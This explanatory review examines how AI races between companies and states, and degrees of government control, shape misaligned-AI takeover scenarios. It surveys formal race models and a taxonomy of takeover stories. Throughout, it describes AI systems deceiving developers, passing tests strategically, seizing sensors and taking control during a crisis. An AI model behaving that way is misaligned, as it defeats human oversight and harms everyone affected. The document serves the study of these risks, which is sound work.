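# Geopolitical racing and state involvement in misaligned AI takeover scenarios

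## What racing and state involvement mean in a takeover scenario

Many researchers who study advanced AI think people could lose control of it, and some have described step by step how that might happen. Governments play very different roles in these scenarios. In some, the United States and China race to build the most capable systems, and the race is why nobody stops when warning signs appear. In others, people lose control even though only companies are involved, or one project has no close competitor. It matters for policy how much the outcome depends on rivalry between states and how much on government control of AI projects. For example, a treaty between the United States and China might prevent the disaster in some scenarios but do almost nothing in others.

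### Takeover, misalignment and trust

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals people do not want make the most consequential decisions about the future. It need not be violent or sudden. Control could pass over decades to many systems that run companies and ministries, or within weeks to a single system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race between the two powers: the rival might win, the race might start a war, or humans might lose control of the AI they had built. Only the third is an AI takeover, and a state that used obedient AI to dominate everyone else would be a different kind of catastrophe.

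A takeover therefore needs misaligned models, meaning trained AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers meant to give them. Rendall and colleagues explain how this can happen. Developers train a model partly by rewarding it, but the reward only approximates what they want, so a capable model may find unintended ways to earn it. Even when the model behaves well, many different goals could have produced that behaviour, and the difference may show only after training, when the model is in use.

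*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide for policymakers from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines misalignment more widely as any behaviour that diverges from what developers or users intended, including telling someone to walk to the car wash. The narrower sense matters more for takeover because a model with lasting aims of its own may have reason to hide them. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, uses the term "deceptive alignment" for cases where a model has misaligned goals and strategically deceives people to achieve them. Nobody knows how often much more capable systems will turn out this way. Rose Hadshar, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found little basis for extreme confidence in either direction.

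A model is untrusted if its developers cannot rule out that it is working against them. An untrusted model may be harmless, and a trusted one may be misaligned. Tests provide limited evidence, since the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour. Finding out more takes time, and a race leaves developers with less of it. A developer with no competitors can shelve an untrusted model for a year. If a rival is three months behind, the same developer could lose its lead by waiting, so it has to decide whether its suspicion justifies the delay.

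A scenario is an account of one way events could go, told in order and in enough detail that a reader can see who decides what, and why. It does not prove that the events will happen, but writing down every step forces the author to explain what keeps the process moving and lets critics point to the step that seems wrong. Many scenarios have a branch point, a decision at which the story splits into different endings. In AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the branch point comes when the leading American company must choose between continuing with a model that has lied to its researchers and going back to a weaker one.

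Researchers compare takeover scenarios using classifying variables, which are questions they can ask of every scenario, such as whether the AI's abilities jump suddenly or rise gradually, and whether one system takes over or many do. A variable is useful only if the answers differ between scenarios. Asking whether the AI is highly capable, for example, doesn't help to classify scenarios if the AI is highly capable in all of them. The question must also mean the same thing each time, and "Is there a race?" meets this second requirement poorly.

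### Three things people call a race

Writers on takeover often use the term competitive pressures, meaning incentives of any kind, commercial or military, to develop or deploy a risky system so as not to fall behind. That is broad on purpose. It lumps together companies chasing customers and governments that fear each other, and a reader can easily slide from there to a third thing, a government running an AI project itself. Each can occur without the other two:

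- Commercial competition: two companies in one country fight over the same customers, no foreign project is anywhere near them, and the government leaves both alone.
- Rivalry between states: two hostile countries each have a single private laboratory that sells only at home, and the governments confine themselves to subsidies and export controls.
- Government control: after an accident, a government takes over the only laboratory capable of advanced work, and no other country is in a position to compete.

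Real situations mix racing and state involvement. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four broad futures. In Light-Touch, private companies race and the government mostly watches. In US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than human experts at everything that matters, and to impose its control on AI development worldwide. In Threat of Sabotage, hostile powers slow each other's projects by threatening to sabotage them. The fourth is an internationally agreed halt, which they favour.

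Two researchers rate the risk of losing control as high in the first two scenarios, middling under sabotage and low under a halt. Their ratings are weak evidence because they strongly favour the halt. Still, the sabotage scenario illustrates that hostile states need not race, since intense rivalry between them slows development there.

Governments can also control AI development without racing. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* compares a project jointly sponsored and overseen by several governments with a US-only government project and with private enterprise. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than humans can.) A companion piece, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, lists a greater likelihood of monopoly as a possible advantage over private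 enterprise, because a monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment. It might also concentrate power and reduce innovation. Greater government involvement could therefore reduce racing, at least if few serious competitors remain outside the project.

The distinction between races among companies and races among states matters for remedies because a government can restrain two companies under its laws, but no authority has the same power over two governments. Rendall and colleagues argue more generally that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a state, but that this is much harder outside one. A remedy for one kind of race can also intensify another. If the US government merged its leading laboratories to end the competition among them, the Chinese government might well interpret the merger as a weapons programme.

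### How far a government can be inside a project

State involvement means a government's part in an AI project, whatever that part is. It comes in degrees, which run roughly from less control to more:

1. Regulator. The government sets rules from outside. It may demand reports, inspect, or require a licence. An American executive order of 2023 obliged developers to notify the government of very large training runs and to hand over the results of safety tests, though it never prescribed particular tests. President Trump reversed it in January 2025.
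2. Customer. The government buys models or the use of them. A large customer has a say in what the supplier builds, and a military one may object when a supplier forbids a use that the law permits.
3. Security partner. The government helps protect the project and gets a view of its insides in return: early access to new models, joint testing, vetted staff. The help may be hard to do without. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing a model without government assistance.
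4. Joint manager. Officials share the decisions about what to train and when to deploy it, for instance through seats on a board or a committee that can overrule the company.
5. Owner. The state holds the assets and directs the work, as the United States did with its wartime atomic bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, although contractors employed most of the workers.

The forms of state involvement are ordered by how much control the government has, and share ownership is a poor guide to control. A government that owns a tenth of a company's stock may have less say over a training run than one that owns no stock but jointly manages the company.

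In soft nationalization, a government directs private AI companies through contracts, emergency powers or forced consolidation, without owning them. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how this might work in the United States under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and gives the president authority over how essential materials and services are distributed. By using these powers to claim most of the available computing capacity, the government could make advanced training impossible outside its own project without buying a company. Whether it could do this in practice is contested, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

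The meaning of "soft" varies between sources. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* applies it to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, which are partial ownership under the definition above. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, uses a sense closer to the one here but starts with less government involvement. It describes a staged escalation in which the government first learns what laboratories are doing, then makes some of their work conditional on its permission, then integrates them into its own operations, and seizes them only if all that fails or a crisis hits. According to the article, the United States had become an evaluator, early user and security partner of its leading laboratories, but not their owner or operator.

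The ladder fits China less well. The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering", in which Beijing can shape a private laboratory through procurement, standards, licensing and the allocation of computing capacity, and has little need to own it. A Chinese regulator may therefore have more influence over a project than an American joint manager would. Anyone comparing scenarios across countries has to look at what the government can make the project do, since its formal title may mislead.

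Security-state control means control of an AI project by defence and intelligence agencies, with clearances and secrecy. It can come with any of the last three degrees, but state ownership doesn't require it, since a civilian research ministry could own a project outright and publish its results. Security-state control could plausibly raise or lower takeover risk. Clearances and guarded buildings make theft harder, which protects a lead. They also reduce the number of people who could notice that something is wrong with a model, and Rendall and colleagues worry that secrecy makes robust public debate about the dangers harder. Apollo Research raises a further problem with the frameworks for vetting AI in national security, which rest on the principles that a system will dependably do what its developers and users intend and that they can switch it off if it does not. A model that hides its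 goals and abilities could defeat both principles.

### What makes a race intense

Race intensity is how much each competitor expects to lose by delaying. It depends on the size of the lead, the number of rivals and the enmity between them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes all three factors in the first formal model of an AI race.

The lead is the time by which one project is ahead of the next, usually given in months. (The 2013 model uses a similar measure, the gap in capability.) A project with a one-year lead can spend three months investigating a suspicious AI model and still be first, but with a two-month lead it would lose first place. Theft of a model can eliminate a lead overnight, which is one reason security often comes up in debates about racing.

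More rivals generally make things worse. Each one can shorten the leader's lead but not lengthen it, and each is another party that has to agree before everyone slows down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result about companies from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed. The paper also separates competition from two other reasons to hurry, which would remain even if a developer had no rivals. Developers discount benefits that arrive later, and others bear part of the harm from the risks they take.

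Enmity is how bad a rival's success is for a competitor, on a scale where 1 means as bad as disaster. Armstrong and colleagues give a team a value of 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe one, where *e* is the enmity. At *e* = 0, the team does not care who builds the safe AI. The scale can describe any competitors, not only states, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies it to firms.

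A simple example shows how enmity, *e*, affects the risk a team will accept. Suppose a team can stop, in which case its rival is certain to succeed safely, or press on and be certain to win, with a probability *p* of disaster. Stopping is worth 1 − *e* and pressing on is worth 1 − *p*, so the team presses on whenever *p* is smaller than *e*. It will accept a risk of up to 10 percent at an enmity of 0.1, and up to 90 percent at 0.9. A careless rival makes stopping less attractive. With an enmity of 0.5 and a rival that has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, stopping is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the team would accept up to a 60 percent risk of its own. Real competitors have other options, such as slowing down a little, but greater enmity still makes them willing to accept more risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar concern from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang,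 who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

A competitor would value a rival's success so low mostly because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition. A competitor that expects this has little reason to settle for second place. However, a lead of months does not automatically become a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher list this conversion as a separate challenge for a US National Project, alongside keeping the lead and avoiding misaligned systems. If the winner's AI is misaligned and escapes control, the AI may hold the advantage instead of a state.

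All of this depends on competitors' expectations, which can be wrong. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which a country in a race would be unlikely to do. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if talk of a race takes hold, and a race that began with such a misperception would be as intense as any other.

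Racing could be classified as a cause of takeover, a condition for it, or a separate dimension of takeover scenarios. It is a cause if it brings the takeover about, and a condition if it lets other causes, above all misalignment, do so. It is a separate dimension if it varies independently of how the takeover happens, in which case anyone classifying scenarios should record it on its own, as they would the speed of AI progress. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) in effect treats racing as a condition, listing unsafe development races under "hazardous social conditions" that make other risks more likely. Barnett and Scher do the same by putting racing among the factors that worsen the risk of losing control. But both works classify types of risk, and racing may look more like a cause at a branch point in a scenario, where someone gives it as the reason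 for not stopping.

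## 2013 to 2023: models of a race that erodes safety

The worry that racing could make AI more dangerous predates any formal model of it. Shulman (2011) compared a possible AI arms race with the race to build nuclear weapons. It argued that in an AI race a small research lead might produce a huge military gap, accidents during development could be catastrophic, and arms control treaties would be harder to verify and enforce. States would therefore have more to gain from controlling AI than from nuclear treaties, but more trouble agreeing on how to do it. Two years later Armstrong and colleagues, including Shulman, mathematically modeled one part of that argument, the temptation to skimp on safety to finish first. Their report came out at Oxford in October 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

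### How the 2013 model works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The payoffs are the ones given earlier, so a rival's safe AI is worth 1 − *e* to a team with enmity *e*.

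The number µ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by several points, so dropping every precaution rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.1, a team can overtake almost any rival by cutting its safety slightly.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In equilibrium, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, gains as much as it loses. It gains a slightly better chance of winning, and beating an equally careful rival is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*. It loses ε in every case where it would have won anyway, because its AI is now less safe.

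In the simplest case, no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were roughly in this position in 2013, since they knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI was. All the teams choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. The gain is ε*es*/µ and the loss is ε/*n*, so they balance at *s* = µ/(*en*).

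When each team knows its own capability, *x*, but nobody else's, stronger teams can take more precautions and the team with the highest *x* still wins. A team with capability *x* therefore beats all its rivals with probability (*x*/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. The balance condition becomes *es*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Safety proportional to capability, *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), solves it.

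If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the top two teams matter. To overtake a leader with safety *s* and a capability lead of Δ, the runner-up would have to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore has no reason to try to overtake as long as the leader's safety is at most Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses exactly that level. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety.

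Averaging the winner's risk over all possible capabilities gives the total risk. Safety can't exceed 1, so the formulas change once µ is large enough for some or all winners to reach that limit.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Total risk at low µ | Total risk at higher µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ / (*en*) | 1 − µ / (*en*) | 0, from µ = *en* |
| Their own capability | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ / [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / [(*n* + 1)µⁿ], from µ = *en* − *e* + 1 |
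| Everyone's capability | Δ / *e* | 1 − µ / [*e*(*n* + 1)] | 1 − µ / [*e*(*n* + 1)] + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / [*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ], from µ = *e* |

For two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the private-information risk is 1 − 2/(3 × 1.5), or 56 percent. The public-information risk is 1 − 1/1.5 + 0.125/1.5, or 42 percent. Other cases work the same way:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
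| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These results are useful for comparison rather than as forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure µ or *e* for a real race. Less enmity lowers the risk in every case, and so does a higher µ. Extra teams usually raise it, except when information is private and µ is high, because a larger field then makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team taking big risks.

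### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Surprisingly, teams do best when they don't know where anyone stands in the race. A team without this information can only guess how much cutting safety would help, so it chooses a level of safety suited to an average position. A runner-up that can see the leader's position knows exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win, so the leader has to cut its own safety until trying to overtake it isn't worthwhile.

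When information is private, strong teams give up part of their advantage for safety, which pushes all teams' scores closer together. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1 but scores only from 0 to 0.5. A small cut in safety therefore moves a team past twice as many possible rivals as it would if scores were as spread out as capabilities.

This bunching also explains why private information becomes the more dangerous of the two when enmity falls. At *e* = 1 the risks happen to be equal, because average safety is 1/3 in both cases. A privately informed winner has an average capability of 2/3 and a safety of half its capability, while a publicly informed winner has an average lead of 1/3 and a safety equal to its lead. Halving the enmity halves the lead that a publicly informed team needs for complete safety, and a quarter of all races have a lead that big. Privately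 informed teams respond much less because, although winning is worth less to them, their scores now bunch between 0 and 0.33, so a team that cuts safety overtakes even more rivals. Even the strongest possible team accepts a 33 percent risk.

Raising µ instead favours private information. With private information, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means every team must be weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. Public information is dangerous whenever the runner-up is close, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

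If two rival states spy on each other successfully, they move from private to public information. In the table, this lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent for two moderately hostile states with µ = 1, but raises it from 33 to 42 percent for two bitter enemies with µ = 2. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity and µ are low and to keep it secret otherwise, but note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

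Real spies also steal technology, which can shrink the leader's lead. In the public case, halving a lead smaller than *e* halves the leader's safety. One state may spy much better than the other, and the 2013 model doesn't cover this because all its teams are equally well informed.

### What the 2013 model leaves out

The model gives governments no separate role. A "team" could be a company or a ministry, and no higher authority can inspect, fine or merge the teams. Enmity is the same between every pair of teams.

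Each team also chooses its AI's safety level, so it knows exactly how safe the AI is. This excludes cases where a team can't be sure it can trust its AI. For example, a team might believe its safety level was 0.9 because a deceptive AI had passed all its tests, when the actual risk was far larger.

The teams choose once and simultaneously, so no evidence arrives during the race and there is no moment at which a warning sign could change someone's mind. Nor can anybody stop. A team can choose complete safety and probably lose, but some team always builds the AI. (*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) later analysed a game in which two firms can pause.)

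These omissions limit the model's value as evidence on whether racing causes takeover. A team without rivals would choose *s* = 1 and face no risk, so the model assumes that racing causes disaster. It shows how rivalry could lead sensible people to accept terrible odds, but not how much danger would remain without rivalry, which depends on how hard alignment is.

### Luck

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states and adds luck. Its decisiveness parameter, *m*, sets how much a lead in score improves a state's odds of winning. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. At *m* = 6 a state that leads by 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time, and as *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

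More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a state has little reason to give up safety if doing so barely improves its chances of winning. Ignorance is still at least as safe as private information, but whether public information is safer than private information now depends on *m*. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information is riskier when *m* is above about 6 and safer below that. Spying between bitter rivals could therefore reduce risk early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and increase it near the end, when both sides can see what remains to be done.

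The best historical illustration of these models is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their production of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 and it had 40. Accurate information might have prevented the rush. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, however, the Americans learned that they were narrowly behind and sped up. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, because nobody measured decisiveness or enmity, and a missile stockpile is not much like a technology that might act against its builder.

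Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so both take fewer and the risk rises. This version fits AI takeover better, because a misaligned model could escape from the project in second place. In one extension, they assume, based on evidence about casualties in war, that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do. The autocracy then chooses less safety, and so does a democracy racing against it, compared with a race between two democracies.

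### Time and the option to wait

The length of a race may matter as much as who is in it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who work through many rounds towards a final prize. Safe developers give up some of their gains and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers move faster by a factor *v*, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers copy whoever is doing well rather than calculating an equilibrium.

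In a short race, where the final prize outweighs everything earned on the way, safe development is better for the group when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, but it spreads by imitation only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, those thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Regulation helps between them, where everyone drifts into unsafe development even though all would do better by being safe. In a long race, the earnings in each round count for more and safe developers tend to take over, so believing that the finish line is close can itself do harm.

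Han and colleagues conclude that below 33 percent, regulation would do harm, because unsafe development is then better for the group. That conclusion doesn't apply to takeover, because their measure of welfare counts only what the competitors earn, and a misaligned AI that took control would also affect everyone else.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can delay deploying a technology. Each state has one of three levels of technical knowledge and may move up a level by chance in any period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better (if it has one), or wait. At the top level the technology is completely safe, so a state benefits from waiting if its rival also waits.

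A laggard that is far behind or only moderately hostile waits. One that is very hostile and has a decent chance of success with its cruder technology risks deploying it, and the leader may then take risks as well, to end the race first. A laggard that catches up can get the same performance more safely and often does, so a close race is safer than one with a capable, desperate laggard. In the 2013 model with public information, a bigger lead is always safer because the runner-up never builds anything. When the runner-up can deploy, a lead protects less reliably. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe development to falling behind, in an experimental game.

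Taken literally, this suggests that other countries could sometimes reduce the danger by helping a laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice and think that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk, but most of the other things a government might change sometimes do.

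Even safety research may not reduce the overall risk. In one of the paper's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back while one is ahead if deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. Below about 17 percent, both always deploy it. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because both states would stop waiting.

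Even closely related models differ on how serious this effect is. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Trager and colleagues in which developers respond to cheaper safety by pursuing more performance, which can cancel out the whole benefit. Total risk rises in that model only under restrictive assumptions, and the announcement calls such a rise highly unlikely in practice. In both models, making systems safer reduces risk in the most reckless races, because developers who are already deploying the most powerful systems available to them have no further risks to take on. If a race is that intense, the case for safety research is stronger than the 20 percent example suggests.

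### Changing the incentives

Several later papers model ways to get competitors to slow down voluntarily. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* keeps the 2013 model but lets firms pledge a share of any enormous profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity. Suppose enmity is 0.9, the firms pledge half the prize, and each regards the money going to those causes as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity falls to 0.5. For two firms with public information and µ = 1, the risk drops from 63 to 42 percent. The pledge is hard to enforce because a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have even less to fear from a court.

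Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, look for a bargain that holds without outside enforcement. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard stays out of the race for the most dangerous technology, roughly as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. In their model, cash payments fail because the leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard, foreseeing this, would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. When the stakes are high, though, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. They find that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, but their main model assumes that both sides can measure research progress,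 which would be hard in practice.

A government could also influence safety through the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, while an outside party, such as a government or a cloud provider, influences the price. Raising the price for every developer improves safety only if safety becomes hard enough to achieve as performance grows. A small subsidy for a single developer can do harm, but a large enough one can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily low, because the developer can stay ahead of its rivals while still devoting enough computing power to safety.

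A government that backed one national project would get this benefit only if the project was well ahead of every serious rival, including foreign ones. If two rival governments each subsidised their own project, neither would have that security.

Jensen and colleagues also let developers disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. Helping a developer usually makes everyone safer if it is much more worried than its competitors, but often makes things worse if it is only somewhat more worried. Their model comes closer than the others to representing a dispute over whether an AI can be trusted, although the developers learn nothing during the race that could settle it.

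## 2014 to 2021: takeover scenarios with companies but few governments

The formal race models describe competitors' incentives, but not how an AI takeover would happen. Other researchers wrote scenarios of how one might, and in most of them companies build the AI while governments stay in the background. This work considered racing but neglected governments. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* says that governments' methods and motives for taking control of AGI seem underexplored.

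Some writers expected governments to get involved even in the classic scenario, in which a single AI suddenly becomes superintelligent. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made that scenario famous. In a passage that Carrigan (2023) quotes in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Bostrom expects the major intelligence agencies to start monitoring AI researchers once prestigious scientists think superintelligence may be close. An undated essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, predicts that the US military would at some point confiscate the project from Google or Facebook, unless it was already secretly ahead of them. People usually retell the scenario without either forecast, and with an unspecified organisation training the AI.

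### Seven scenarios and three variables

By 2021 there were so many takeover scenarios that researchers had trouble telling them apart. That September, two researchers published a taxonomy that classified seven prominent scenarios by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one AI system takes over or many do, and how the AI is misaligned. In outer misalignment, training rewards the wrong thing and the AI learns to pursue it. In inner misalignment, the AI learns a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

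| Scenario | What happens | Speed | AIs | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One AI becomes superintelligent before anyone can respond | Sudden | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Several AIs become superintelligent within months and divide the economy between them | Sudden | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | AIs that pursue easy measures, such as reported crime, slowly gain most of the influence | Gradual | Many | Outer, mild |
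| Another alignment failure story | AIs keep everything looking good, and eventually seize the sensors | Gradual | Many | Outer, worse |
| Production web | Automated companies maximise output and use up what people need to survive | Gradual | Many | Outer, severe |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | AIs that behaved well for strategic reasons take control during a crisis | Gradual | Many | Inner |
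| Soft takeoff | One AI pulls ahead of many others until it can defeat all opposition | Gradual | One | Outer or inner |

Paul Christiano wrote the alignment failure story and both parts of "What failure looks like". Andrew Critch wrote the flash economy and the production web. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the soft takeoff and later co-wrote AI 2027.

The taxonomy includes competitive pressures in a second list, "other variables", with the question of to what extent they "cause or exacerbate the catastrophe". The three key variables were chosen because they were enough to tell these seven scenarios apart, so the placement of competition in the second list doesn't imply that it was considered less important.

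### How much pressure each scenario needs

A follow-up nine days later compared the scenarios on four more properties: the human decisions they depend on, the pressure to deploy AI despite the danger, the capabilities an AI would need to take over, and how well short-term fixes can correct misaligned systems (the "hackability" of alignment).

Its main finding is that the slow scenarios need strong competitive pressures and the fast ones don't. If an AI becomes superintelligent almost overnight, nobody has time to respond, so the scenario needs only a reason why somebody built the AI, and perhaps why they released it. In a slow scenario, people use misaligned systems for years, often through a series of accidents, so there must also be a reason why they don't stop. Strong incentives provide that reason. The slow scenarios can assume less about the AIs' abilities, though, because by the time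 of the takeover the AIs already run factories and drones.

| Scenario | Pressure assumed | Who exerts it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | None needed after release, though a race may come first | Rival developers seeking profit or military power |
| Flash economy | Enough for a first release, then strong resistance to regulation | Those who benefit from the fast-growing economy |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Quite strong | Companies and their stakeholders, perhaps also rival states |
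| Another alignment failure story | Somewhat strong | Companies and their shareholders |
| Production web | Very strong | Competing companies and stakeholders who weaken regulation |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Strong enough to outlast repeated disasters | Not specified |
| Soft takeoff | A race for military or economic dominance | The leading government or research group and its rivals |

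These ratings are less certain than they look, because analysts can't measure the pressure in an imagined world and instead infer it from the fact that people carried on. The taxonomy says that the alignment failure story probably needs more pressure than part 1 of "What failure looks like" (or faster progress), because its accidents are more visible and people still don't stop. The follow-up says it needs less, because people in the story put much more joint effort into fixing faulty systems. Both arguments are reasonable.

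The main finding is therefore about what makes a slow scenario believable. It is not evidence that real pressures will be strong, and if they are weak, slow takeovers are less likely.

The label also covers more than competition. The follow-up gives three reasons to expect strong pressure. The first is short-term economic and military incentives. The second is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from misaligned systems will have the money and motive to weaken oversight. The third is ambiguity, since life may be improving in every way that people can measure and the systems may not yet have done anything obviously wrong. Only the first has much to do with rivals, so an agreement that ended every race would leave the other two problems in place. A company with no competitors could still lobby against regulation, and a government with the only advanced project could still misread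 the evidence about its AI.

Hackability, or how reliably short-term fixes work on misbehaving AI systems, affects how much pressure a takeover scenario needs. There is no takeover if the fixes always work, and if they never work, repeated accidents may frighten people into slowing down. According to the follow-up, the middle case is more dangerous, because fixes work on weaker systems and then fail on stronger ones. Each successful fix makes people more willing to hand over further decisions, so a takeover could happen without anyone feeling pressured to ignore an obvious danger.

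Richard Ngo, whom the follow-up quotes, doubts that people would keep deploying AI after serious accidents. He argues that an unprecedentedly harmful catastrophe should attract unprecedented support for preventing it, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't use nuclear weapons in every war where these might have given them a temporary advantage. The follow-up replies that this analogy holds only if a smaller disaster of the same kind has already happened, harm follows quickly from a bad decision, and everyone is sure beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic. AI may meet none of these conditions.

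Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which was already circulating in 2021, draws the opposite analogy, to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began paying attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s, yet emissions remained a problem decades later. Carlsmith points out that harm from AI might come faster and be more traceable than harm from carbon dioxide, which would make a response easier.

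Both analogies are partly about how governments dealt with each other. Nuclear restraint rested on deterrence between two states, and climate policy has suffered because each country pays for its own cuts while all of them benefit. The follow-up uses the comparisons to judge how strong the incentives to deploy AI might be, but doesn't discuss what governments could do about those incentives.

### Where governments do appear

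The follow-up gives governments a direct part in the soft takeoff, where one crucial decision is that a "government or research group" centralises research and gains a strong lead. One of the incentives also involves governments, since even early forms of transformative AI might give a state an unchallengeable military advantage.

Governments have their largest role in Automated War, one of four new scenarios that the follow-up creates by varying its assumptions. Countries put AI systems in charge of drone armies, automated factories and surveillance. The systems pursue their operators' goals well, but they model each other badly and misjudge who would win a fight. This leads to arms races, and then to wars that the systems have committed to in advance and that their operators can't call off. Governments make the fatal decision to automate military command, but they have no further influence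 on events.

The original stories involve governments more than the summaries suggest. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines that the leading AI companies "go quiet" and that several either attract huge investments or become state property with effectively unlimited funding. The leading companies keep their discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. The project with the most secrets therefore pulls ahead, even though the rest of the world combined makes more discoveries.

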